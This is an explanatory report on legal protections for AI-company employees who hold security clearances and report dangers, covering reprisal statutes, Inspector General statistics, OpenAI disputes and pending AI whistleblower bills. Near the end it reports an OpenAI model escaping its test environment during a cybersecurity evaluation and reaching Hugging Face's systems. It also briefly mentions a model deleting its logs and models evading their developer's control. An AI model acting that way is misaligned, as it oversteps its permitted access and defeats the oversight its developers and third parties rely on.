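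A contractor's employee may also have a free-speech claim against the government if officials were responsible for the firing. A judge recently let one such case proceed after officials tried to move it to another court (Santiago, 2026, *Court lets fired contractor employee pursue free-speech retaliation claim*).

### The statute against clearance reprisals

Congress has provided a remedy outside the courts for retaliatory clearance decisions. Presidential Policy Directive 19, issued in 2012, forbade agencies from affecting someone's access to classified information as a reprisal. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a government guide, tells employees to take reprisal complaints to their agency's Inspector General. In 2014 Congress put a similar ban into 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), and in 2018 it extended the ban to protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and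 grantees. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* contains the current text. Unlike the intelligence whistleblower law, section 3341(j) covers work for every executive agency.

The ban in section 3341(j) applies to "agency personnel" who make, recommend or approve clearance decisions. It doesn't apply to a company manager who files a false report, so an engineer may need to use section 4701 against the manager's company and section 3341(j) against the government. Under either section, a company could argue that an other transaction agreement doesn't make it a contractor.

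The two laws protect different reports. Section 3341(j) covers reports to an Inspector General, the head of the contracting agency, an agency supervisor responsible for the subject, and supervisors in the employee's own chain of command. It doesn't list contracting officers, the Justice Department or a company's compliance office. An engineer who reports false billing only to the contracting officer may therefore be protected from being fired but not from losing the clearance. Both laws protect a report to the Inspector General. The main list also omits Congress, but the section states that nothing in it authorizes action against the clearance of someone who lawfully informs Congress.

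The appeal works like this:

1. The employee has 90 days from notice of the decision to appeal within the agency. For contractor staff, that means the agency that awarded the contract.
2. An Inspector General investigates and reports to the agency head, normally within 180 days.
3. The employee wins if the disclosure contributed to the decision, unless the agency shows it would have done the same thing anyway.
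4. An employee who loses has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence, who must tell the congressional intelligence committees about any order in the case.

In a clearance case, the agency only has to show that its explanation is more likely than not true, whereas a company under section 4701 must prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence. The reviewer must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat. An employee will find it hard to win if the agency can point to one real security lapse.

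The employee also cannot appeal a suspension made for an investigation if it lasts no more than a year, or if the agency head certifies that a longer suspension is needed to prevent imminent harm. The researcher's project may be over, and the model retired, before an appeal is possible.

If the employee wins, the agency must restore them, as nearly as practicable, to the position they would have been in. It can also award back pay and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. *Egan* lets Congress authorize judicial review, but Congress wrote that this section doesn't permit or require it.

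Contractor employees formally get the same review as federal employees, but it helps them less. The policies behind the section are supposed to let people keep their "government employment status" during an appeal where practicable, but an AI company's engineer doesn't have that status. An agency that restores its own analyst's clearance can also restore the analyst's job, but it can't do the same for the engineer because it doesn't employ them. The engineer might win the appeal after eighteen months and still have to find a new sponsor.

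### The state secrets privilege

Even a strong claim against a company can fail because the evidence is secret. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a civil case if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about three civilian engineers, employed by contractors, who died when a bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 during a test of secret equipment. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed very little about the equipment.

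The head of the responsible department must formally claim the state secrets privilege after personally considering the matter. A company can't claim it, but the government can intervene in a lawsuit between private parties to do so. If the judge upholds the claim, the evidence is excluded, however much the employee needs it.

Sometimes the case continues without that evidence. It ends if the employee can't prove the claim without it, the company can't present a valid defense without it, or any trial would risk exposing the secret. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit voted six to five to dismiss a suit against a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to secret interrogations. The dissenters would have let the plaintiffs try to prove their case with public evidence.

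Sibel Edmonds came closest to the position of a cleared AI researcher. She was a contract linguist at the FBI who reported security breaches and poor work in its translation unit, and the FBI ended her contract in 2002. The Justice Department's Inspector General found that her allegations were at least a contributing factor in that decision. A federal judge had already dismissed her lawsuit under the state secrets privilege, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2005 despite the Inspector General's finding.

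If an engineer is fired after reporting a fault in a secret targeting model and sues, the risk that the court will dismiss the claim depends on what each side needs to prove. A case about a firing over false invoices may be decided on emails, dates and performance reviews. But if the company says it removed the engineer for mishandling a particular operation, it may need to reveal secret details of that operation to defend itself, and the judge may have to dismiss a claim the engineer could otherwise have won.

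### Disputes that leave no judgment

Contractor employees have had mixed results in court. A California jury awarded about $1.5 million to a man whose company fired him after he reported receiving unauthorized access to another contractor's classified information, according to the law firm Proskauer. In March 2020, a nurse at Loyal Source, a military contractor, won a ruling that a contractor cannot defend a reprisal by saying a government official requested it. That September, a jury found for a company in what was apparently the same case, according to *Denver Team Obtains Complete Defense Verdict in Federal Jury Trial*, an account by the company's lawyers, Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani.

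These cases can't establish how often cleared employees suffer reprisals or how often they get a remedy. A company with damaging emails has good reason to settle, usually confidentially, and arbitrators seldom publish their decisions. Few people can afford to bring a claim, so many never do. In a suit against the contractor Vectrus, three of the employees' claims failed before trial and a jury upheld the rest (Tenth Circuit (2020)). The employees recovered about $620,000, and the court set their lawyers' fees at $2.7 million, according to Zuckerman Law. Vectrus had to pay those fees because the employees won, but a lawyer who takes such a case can't count on recovering fees.

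Clearance disputes are even less attractive. A lawyer with nearly 15 years of whistleblower and clearance cases told Congress in 2006 that litigation was "simply not worth the minuscule chance of success" (testimony posted online by FAS, a scientists' policy group). Congress has since passed section 3341(j), but appeals under it take place inside agencies and rarely produce documents that outsiders can read. Complaints to Inspectors General leave a fuller record, since every claim under section 4701 must start with one.

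## What complaint records and official reviews show

The complaint records do not show how often contractor employees win. The Defense Department's Inspector General takes reprisal complaints from service members, civilian staff and contractor employees, and mostly counts them together. According to the published figures, most complaints end without an investigation, and few investigations lead to a finding of reprisal. Some of those findings were against contractors.

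### Complaints across the Defense Department

The Inspector General's office, DoD OIG, reports to Congress every six months. The reprisal sections of its two reports for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) give no complaint totals, but its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* for April to September 2022 records 1,025 complaints received by Inspectors General across the department. That total includes complaints of "restriction", in which a service member alleges that someone tried to stop them from contacting Congress or an Inspector General.

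The offices closed 988 complaints in the same period, some of them left over from earlier ones.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share of the 988 closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without an investigation | 783 | 79% |
| Withdrawn | 67 | 7% |
| Settled through mediation | 22 | 2% |
| Fully investigated | 116 | 12% |

Of the 116 investigations, 98 concerned reprisal and 18 concerned restriction. Investigators substantiated 11 of the reprisal cases (11 percent) and 5 of the restriction cases (28 percent). Those 16 substantiated cases were less than 2 percent of all closed complaints.

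The 79 percent figure may make a contractor employee's chances look worse than they are. It includes civilian employees whom the office referred to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles most of their complaints. It also includes complaints that arrived too late or didn't suggest reprisal. The report doesn't give separate totals for contractor, civilian and military complainants.

*The Stats Don't Lie*, an older count by the law firm Jackson Kelly, reported that 54 of the 274 reprisal complaints in one half-year, or about 20 percent, came under the contractor statute. If that share held in 2022, contractor employees would have filed about 120 of the 593 complaints that came in through the department's hotline. But Congress has since widened the statute, so the true number could be quite different.

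Counting only substantiated findings also understates how many complainants obtained some relief. Mediation settled 22 complaints in those six months of 2022, twice the number of substantiated reprisal cases. In fiscal 2021 the office settled 29 complaints through mediation, according to Whistleblower Network News. A settlement can include money, a neutral reference, or changing a firing to a resignation in the records.

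Settlements are even more common at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 other laws. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) lists 4,773 favorable outcomes for OSHA complainants from fiscal 2018 to 2023. In 203 of them, OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. The other 96 percent were settlements.

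### Findings against contractors

The next table shows how many reprisal investigations ended in each of four half-year periods. The 2022 figures cover every Inspector General's office in the department, including those of the armed services. The later figures cover only the central office's investigations, so the fall from 98 to 4 doesn't mean that enforcement collapsed.

| Period | Reprisal investigations closed | Substantiated | Rate | Substantiated against a contractor |
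|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 2022 | 98 | 11 | 11% | 0 |
| October 2022–March 2023 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| October 2024–March 2025 | 11 | 2 | 18% | 0 |
| April–September 2025 | 9 | 1 | 11% | 1 |

The contractor in the second row is Systems & Technology Research, a Massachusetts company that DoD OIG named in its report for that period. The one in the last row is Honeywell, according to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

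In fiscal 2025 the central office closed 20 reprisal investigations and substantiated three, or 15 percent. Neither that report nor the one for the first half of the year, by DoD OIG (2025), gives the number of contractor cases among the 20. Ten clearly involved complaints from inside the government, one was the Honeywell case, and the reports don't describe the other nine. The office therefore closed between one and ten contractor investigations and substantiated one, a rate of anywhere from 10 to 100 percent.

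The reprisal sections of the two reports also omit how long the investigations took, so they can't show whether the office meets the statute's 180-day deadline. The office does keep this information, since it published average times for fiscal 2021.

Newer figures are slow to appear. A May 2026 announcement of DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), which uses the department's newer name, gives a total of 15 investigations for October 2025 to March 2026, combining those into reprisal and restriction with those into misconduct by senior officials. Under the deadlines described in Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*, the report for April to September 2026 may not be public until late January 2027.

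None of the contractors in these findings is a leading AI developer, and the reports don't sort contractors by industry. This reveals little about how AI companies treat their staff, because most of these companies' classified work is recent and the reports usually don't name a company when a complaint against it fails or settles.

The reports that led to reprisals in 2022 were also probably very different from any an AI researcher would make. Most in the published summaries concerned hostile workplaces, harassment or broken rules, and one concerned travel fraud. The report closest to the concerns of AI safety staff came from an Army colonel who told senior managers that an office had no intelligence oversight policy. A supervisor reprimanded the colonel and reassigned the colonel's duties. An investigator used to such cases may need a lot of help understanding why a model that deletes its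 logs is dangerous.

### What happens after a finding

A finding by the Inspector General doesn't by itself give an employee their job back. Section 4701 gives the agency head 30 days to decide on a remedy, but in August 2025 the Air Force was still reviewing what to do about Honeywell, at least three months after the Inspector General's report. The Army said that month that its action on an earlier finding, against the Mississippi contractor L.C. Industries, was "pending litigation". The number on that report dates it to September 2024, almost a year earlier. The litigation may have given the Army a good reason to wait, but DoD OIG doesn't explain what it is about.

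A civilian employee of Army Cyber Command got a much better result, though not much faster. The Inspector General issued a report in January 2024. By February 2025, the command had awarded full back pay, about $66,000 in legal fees and $238,000 in damages. It had also removed the firing from the employee's record and restored lost leave. The Army could do this itself because it was the employer, whereas in a contractor's case it has to order a company to act.

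Military commands sometimes take no action even after an investigation substantiates a complaint. The 2022 report describes two cases in which commands did nothing because the colonel responsible had retired before the investigation was complete. In one case, the officer who complained had also retired before the command chose a remedy.

A complaint described in DoD OIG (2026) alleged that a government civilian told the contractor Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services to remove one of its employees from a contract. The employee had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of that civilian. An AI company could face this kind of pressure from its customer.

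### Contractors at civilian agencies

Congress first protected employees of civilian agencies' contractors and grantees through a pilot program, which it later made permanent as section 4712. According to National Law Review's summary of a GAO review of the program's early years, Inspectors General had received 127 reprisal complaints and investigated 44 of them, or 35 percent. None of the investigations completed by then had substantiated a reprisal.

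These figures exclude soldiers and civil servants, so in that respect they are more useful than the defense totals. They also show that the agency process is unreliable for employees. Many of the findings never went to the agency head, although the law required it. An employee could wait months for a decision that nobody had asked the agency head to make, while the time limit for suing kept running.

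GAO's figures predate any improvements the agencies made in response to its recommendations, and they come from a period when the law was new. None of those cases succeeded, which is a bad sign, but the success rate today could be different.

Some civilian Inspectors General are seeing many more retaliation cases. The Energy Department's Inspector General opened 45 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025, up from 5 the year before, according to NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump*. This matters to AI companies that test models with the department, as Anthropic has, but the figure isn't broken down into contractor employees and civil servants. The rise could reflect more reprisals, more willingness to complain, or an office that opens cases more readily. Opening a case also doesn't mean that the employee will win it.

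### Why so few complaints succeed

Many complaints may be weak. People who lose a job for ordinary reasons sometimes believe that an old report was the cause. Others may have suffered a real reprisal for a report that the law doesn't cover. For example, if a company fired an AI researcher for warning an outside evaluator, the Inspector General could reject the complaint without deciding whether the company behaved badly.

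A high standard of proof is a less convincing explanation for contractor cases, because the company bears the heavier burden. Employees face difficulty earlier, when they must show that both the subject and the recipient of their report qualify.

Poor investigation is the most worrying possibility, and there is some evidence of it, though the evidence is old and concerns military cases. *Letter to Pentagon Watchdog To Address Internal Misconduct*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites a GAO review of the department's case records. GAO found that 43 percent of the cases marked "fully investigated" in fiscal 2013 had not been. The Inspector General also had no records for 22 percent of the armed services' investigations that GAO checked.

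Errors like these distort the success rate as well as individual cases. If officials count a complaint as investigated and unsubstantiated when nobody properly looked into it, the rate falls and complainants look less credible than they are. The Inspector General's finding may also hurt the employee in court, where a jury can see it. Comparing these findings with later jury verdicts would help separate weak complaints from weak investigations, but the semiannual reports don't include that comparison.

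### Reprisals through a clearance

The published counts are even less informative about clearances. In fiscal 2021 the central office closed 11 investigations in a category that combined restriction cases, complaints from staff of military shops and clubs, and cases under Presidential Policy Directive 19, which covers clearance reprisals and intelligence employees. The office therefore closed at most 11 clearance cases that year, and probably fewer.

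One clearance case became public after The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, filed a Freedom of Information Act request in April 2025. The complainant had told an Inspector General about programs related to unidentified aerial objects. The complaint alleged that officials then revoked the person's eligibility for classified information and denied them access to compartmented programs. The released report redacts the agency's name and gives little indication of how such complaints usually end.

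In 2022 the Inspector General found that the former head of DCSA's vetting directorate had retaliated against a subordinate for reporting abuse of authority, waste and mismanagement. The case concerned a personnel action, not a clearance, and DCSA corrected it by changing the employee's evaluation. Still, a contractor's employee might be uneasy that it happened in the directorate responsible for vetting.

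### People who never complain

All these figures leave out employees who saw something wrong and kept quiet. GAO's March 2026 review looked at one possible reason, that confidentiality agreements frighten people even when a court wouldn't enforce them.

GAO studied four agencies that receive tips about private companies: the Federal Trade Commission, the Internal Revenue Service, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and OSHA. It did not study the Defense Department. It also interviewed specialists at six organizations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. GAO used its judgment to choose the agencies and organizations, so they aren't a representative sample.

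Most of the specialists told GAO that agreements discourage reports when they are too broad or don't specify which channels remain open. They explained that a court probably won't enforce such an agreement, but the employee may not know that. Two specialists said the cost of hiring a lawyer also discourages people from reporting. Others warned that employers can monitor staff communications and may discover a report that way.

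The explanation is plausible, and these specialists have experience with people deciding whether to report. But GAO did not compare reporting rates under broad and narrow agreements, so its evidence can't show how many reports such agreements prevent. Also, organizations that help whistleblowers mostly meet people who sought help, and those people may differ from those who never told anyone.

The SEC's enforcement record shows that some companies have used agreements that impede reports to the agency. SEC rules forbid this, and the agency can penalize a company for the wording of an agreement even if nobody has suffered retaliation. It brought 11 cases over such interference in fiscal 2024, the most in any year since its whistleblower program began in 2011. One company paid $18 million. The Defense Department's limit on internal confidentiality agreements relies much more on companies' own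 assurances.

Cleared employees probably have more reason to keep quiet than the workers GAO had in mind. Some of the agreements they sign carry real penalties, and they can't share classified details with a lawyer without permission. The whistleblower statement that Congress requires in government nondisclosure agreements is supposed to reduce the fear of speaking up, but it can only help if the agreement includes it.

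At least one of the NSA's nondisclosure agreement forms lacked the required whistleblower provisions. The agency's Inspector General published its *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (NSA OIG, 2026) in August 2026. According to Wagner (2026), two NSA specialists noticed the omission when they opened their own copies of the form during interviews. The Inspector General checked the template and found the same omission. The NSA agreed to fix its forms and planned to make its chief of staff responsible for compliance. People who signed the faulty version keep whatever rights the whistleblower statutes give them, but they may have gone years without reading that those rights exist.

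## Disputes at AI companies and the whistleblower laws written for them

OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements did more than any others to bring AI whistleblowing to Congress's attention. In May 2024 the public learned that the company was pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure agreements or lose their vested equity. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the terms would have barred them indefinitely from criticizing OpenAI, even if they cited only public facts.

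Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, while Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts it at about $1.7 million. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

This dispute did not involve classified information. The agreements protected OpenAI's reputation and business secrets, and the company did not reach its deal for classified networks until almost two years later. The episode shows how a company can use pay to keep people quiet, but not how the government treats someone with a clearance. OpenAI could drop its own terms once they became embarrassing, but only the government can release a signer from the SF 312.

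In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This letter, too, was about the companies' confidentiality rules, not government secrets.

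A more recent case shows how hard it can be to establish why someone was fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her reported concerns were not about classified work.

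### Staff protests over the Pentagon deals

The protests of early 2026 concerned classified work. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 900 employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

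Some OpenAI employees publicly criticized the company's Pentagon deal. Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted on X that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". He later called the internal discussion overwhelming but said he was proud to work where people could speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety, wanted independent lawyers to analyze the amended contract language. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

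Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over the deal after leading OpenAI's hardware and robotics work for more than a year. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they got.

These employees were arguing about a deal for classified networks, but the terms they discussed were public. Neither Nolan nor Gold reports that anyone disclosed classified information or held a clearance. The protests show that some OpenAI staff felt able to criticize a classified contract, but not that a cleared engineer could safely do the same. If an engineer known to work on the classified system had posted McLaughlin's words, readers might have assumed that the judgment came from watching the military use the system.

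Section 4701 also does not protect a post on X, whoever writes it. The employees were relying on their company's tolerance and their own value to it. That can be enough for employees to change a company's policy. In 2018, staff objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, though Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work.

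Altman also told staff that OpenAI can't weigh in on individual uses of its technology, such as whether a particular military operation is good or bad. This makes it harder to understand how the company's cleared researchers serve as a safeguard, since a researcher who objected to an operation would be asking managers to make a judgment Altman had ruled out.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

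The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

"Sensitive" is not a classification level, and neither side's reported account depends on classified material. Wang's March request for lawyers doesn't connect the firing to the Pentagon deal either, since the request came seven months before the firing and the reported dispute is about METR. This case is therefore also weak evidence about clearances.

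Section 4701 doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures, and neither do the newer AI laws and bills. This gap would also affect cleared staff. If OpenAI did fire the three for what they told METR, they would need another basis for protection, such as having raised the same concerns with a manager or a government agency.

None of these accounts describes a reprisal claim by a cleared employee of an AI company. Such a claim could exist without outsiders knowing, because a complaint under section 4701 goes first to an Inspector General and can stay there for months.

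### California's SB 53

California responded first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its whistleblower rules apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models with a very large amount of computing power. Some of the law's other requirements apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

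Gantt explains that SB 53 protects only those California employees at these companies who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but an engineer who installs the same model on a military network may not. The law does not cover contractors or outside auditors.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, or a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways:

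- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model engages in certain harmful conduct, such as a cyberattack, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

The employee can report to the state Attorney General, to certain federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. The company can't lawfully use a contract, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's, to prevent these reports.

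The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which could rule out many of the dangers a cleared employee is likely to see. If the military lawfully uses a targeting model that confuses ambulances with troop carriers, a report about the resulting strikes probably falls outside SB 53, no matter how many people could die. A report that the same model can help a member of the public make a nerve agent is much more likely to qualify.

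An older California statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers far more people. It protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or within their company, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. It doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, a gap the 2024 letter criticized.

### How far a state law can reach federal secrets

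A state can bar a private company from firing an employee, but it can't authorize that employee to disclose classified information. Federal rules determine who may receive such information, and under the Constitution federal law overrides conflicting state law, so SB 53 can't make California's Attorney General a lawful recipient of classified test results. The employee could tell the Attorney General's office that a concern exists, if that fact is unclassified, but would need federal permission to say more.

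The same limit applies to the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. As LawAI explains, the act gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer can show a lawyer a confidential training method for that purpose, but the act doesn't authorize the lawyer to receive a classified one.

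A cleared employee can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting to a federal official who has a clearance and a need to know. The disclosure is then lawful under federal rules, and California law can still protect the employee's job. The California statutes are better for the employee than section 4701 in one respect, because neither depends on whether an other transaction agreement counts as a contract. Suppose an AI company has only a prototype agreement with the Pentagon and fires an engineer in San Francisco for telling a cleared investigator about illegal surveillance. The engineer may have no claim under section 4701 but a good one under section 1102.5.

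Winning that case could still be hard. The federal government could intervene and claim the state secrets privilege. If the government had ordered the company to remove the engineer, the company could argue that federal law left it no choice. Many newer state laws also don't apply on land under exclusive federal control, which includes some military bases, so an engineer posted to one of those bases could lose protection that colleagues at headquarters have.

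### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a House version. Grassley had already written to Altman about the OpenAI agreements. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a release from Grassley's office that AI employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public and national security.

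The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and not only at AI developers. Gantt describes three subjects that they could report:

1. a security lapse that might let someone easily steal an AI model
2. any violation of federal law during AI development, deployment or use
3. a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety

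The third subject, national security, is the most important for a cleared employee because section 4701 has a similar danger standard that doesn't mention it. An engineer who finds that a foreign intelligence service could manipulate a model that military analysts rely on may have difficulty showing a danger to public health or safety, but find it much easier to show one to national security.

However, the third subject covers only a failure to respond to the danger. An engineer who tells Congress about a flaw the day after finding it may not yet have a failure to report, because the company has had no time to act. On a classified project, the engineer may also be unable to see what the company or the government has done about the flaw.

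The bill would protect reports to Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's boss, according to *S. 1792*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site Legisletter. An employee who suffers reprisal could get the job back, with twice the lost pay. The bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, as Bullock and Arnold point out. No contract or company policy could waive the bill's rights.

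It would probably protect a cleared employee who reports a danger learned from classified work, as long as the disclosure is lawful. Bullock and Arnold describe it as protection for people who "lawfully disclose" wrongdoing to the government, so classified details would have to go to someone with authorized access. Neither they nor Gantt describe a separate channel for classified reports, and the employee would have to arrange one under the existing rules.

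The bill was still in the Senate's labor committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added coverage for contractors, though according to Gantt the original bill already covered independent contractors.

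An amendment of this kind must still be included in the final text that both chambers approve. When Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, the protections were still a proposal. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released another proposal on 4 June 2026. Section 113 of *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors for "any lawful act" of reporting. It defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or operation of AI. Unlike the definition in Grassley's bill, this one doesn't include dangers.

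A danger might still count because Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under the main whistleblower provisions for federal employees. Those provisions include substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An employee would argue that Congress meant this cross-reference to extend the same list to AI companies. A company would answer that the provisions cover only government employees and applicants. The employee's reading seems better, since the cross-reference would otherwise give private employees almost no protection, but Congress could settle the question with a one-sentence amendment.

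The cross-reference is also the source of section 113's only secrecy rules. The federal employees' law generally excludes information that an executive order keeps secret for national defense, but allows classified reports to certain recipients. Section 113 has its own list of recipients, so it is unclear how the two fit together. That list includes the Attorney General, regulatory officials, regulatory and law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and people in the company with authority to deal with misconduct, but it doesn't name Inspectors General. The Defense Department's Inspector General employs criminal investigators and probably counts as a law enforcement agency, but an engineer shouldn't have to argue that the safest recipient under current law qualifies.

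Section 113 has no exclusion for intelligence work, which could be its greatest benefit to cleared staff. If a company fires an engineer for reporting an illegal use of AI at the NSA, the engineer currently can't sue under the intelligence whistleblower law, but could sue the company under the draft. The draft also defines an employer without reference to government contracts, so coverage wouldn't depend on the form of an AI company's Pentagon agreement.

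An employee fired for making a report would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary didn't issue a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The remedies would be reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs. The company couldn't force the case into arbitration.

Employees could miss the deadline for complaining to the Secretary of Labor. Complaints would follow the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days, so an engineer fired on 1 February 2027 would have to complain by 2 May. Under section 4701, the same engineer would have three years to complain to the Inspector General. The draft also sets longer limits for lawsuits, generally three years from when the employee learns the relevant facts and six from the reprisal. The Labor Department's investigators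 might lack the clearances to read the evidence.

The draft would also forbid frontier developers to knowingly make false statements about catastrophic risk in the reports they publish on their models, which would give employees more violations to report. A cleared tester who knows that a company's report on a new model contradicts its classified test results could take this possible AI violation to a cleared official, though the company could redact its published report for national security. These duties would expire after three years. Section 113 has no expiry date, so the whistleblower protection would outlast some of the rules whose violation it covers.

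The draft would also block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that this would cover frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the draft as raising the leading state rules, including those against retaliation, to a national standard. But for a California employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, the draft could replace a clear but narrow right under SB 53 with one that depends on a disputed cross-reference. Section 1102.5 would survive because the draft does not block state laws of general applicability.

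In June the law firm ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it (*House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, 2026). By August Suhas Subramanyam, who had helped release the draft, was pressing for a September committee session on AI legislation called the FRONTIER Act. He wanted the act to include language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

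### A nerve agent recipe on a classified network

Suppose a cleared tester in San Francisco finds, on a classified network, that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. The company plans to release the same model to the public next month. The tester objects, but managers overrule the objection. No law forbids the release. The tester then reports the finding in a secure room to a cleared FBI agent who has a need to know, and the company fires the tester.

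| Law or proposal | Status | Does the danger qualify? | Would the tester have protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Yes, if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries are foreseeable | Probably, if the tester's job includes assessing such risks |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | In force | No, because nobody has broken a law | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In a Senate committee in June 2026 | Yes, because managers failed to deal with it | Probably |
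| Amendment to the defense bill | Offered in June 2026 | Yes, if it keeps the same standard | Probably |
| Great American AI Act draft | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Only through the cross-reference, unless the company also broke a law | Uncertain |

Section 4701 might already protect this tester if the company has an ordinary defense contract and no intelligence customers. The newer texts matter most to people at other kinds of companies.

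If the tester gives the classified instructions to an uncleared congressional aide instead, none of these texts is likely to help. The federal proposals protect only lawful disclosures, and a state can't legalize an unlawful disclosure of federal secrets. None of the texts would restore a clearance that the government revoked.

### The argument over "substantial and specific danger"

Supporters of a danger standard say that AI develops faster than the law. Bullock and Arnold compare AI to the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999, when its legality was still unclear. They imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds weak safeguards, misrepresents the results in public and releases the model anyway. An employee deciding whether to speak up before a disaster couldn't be sure that the company had committed a crime, even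 if a prosecutor might find one afterward.

Sayidali and colleagues cite an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. They also point out that federal employees have had the same standard for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

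The standard would also cover harms that SB 53 leaves out. One example, from LawAI, is a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. LawAI was discussing an earlier draft of SB 53, which set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the law as passed still doesn't include conventional explosives in its list of weapons. Gantt's example is a chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes in its users, which might harm many people without meeting the definition of a catastrophic risk.

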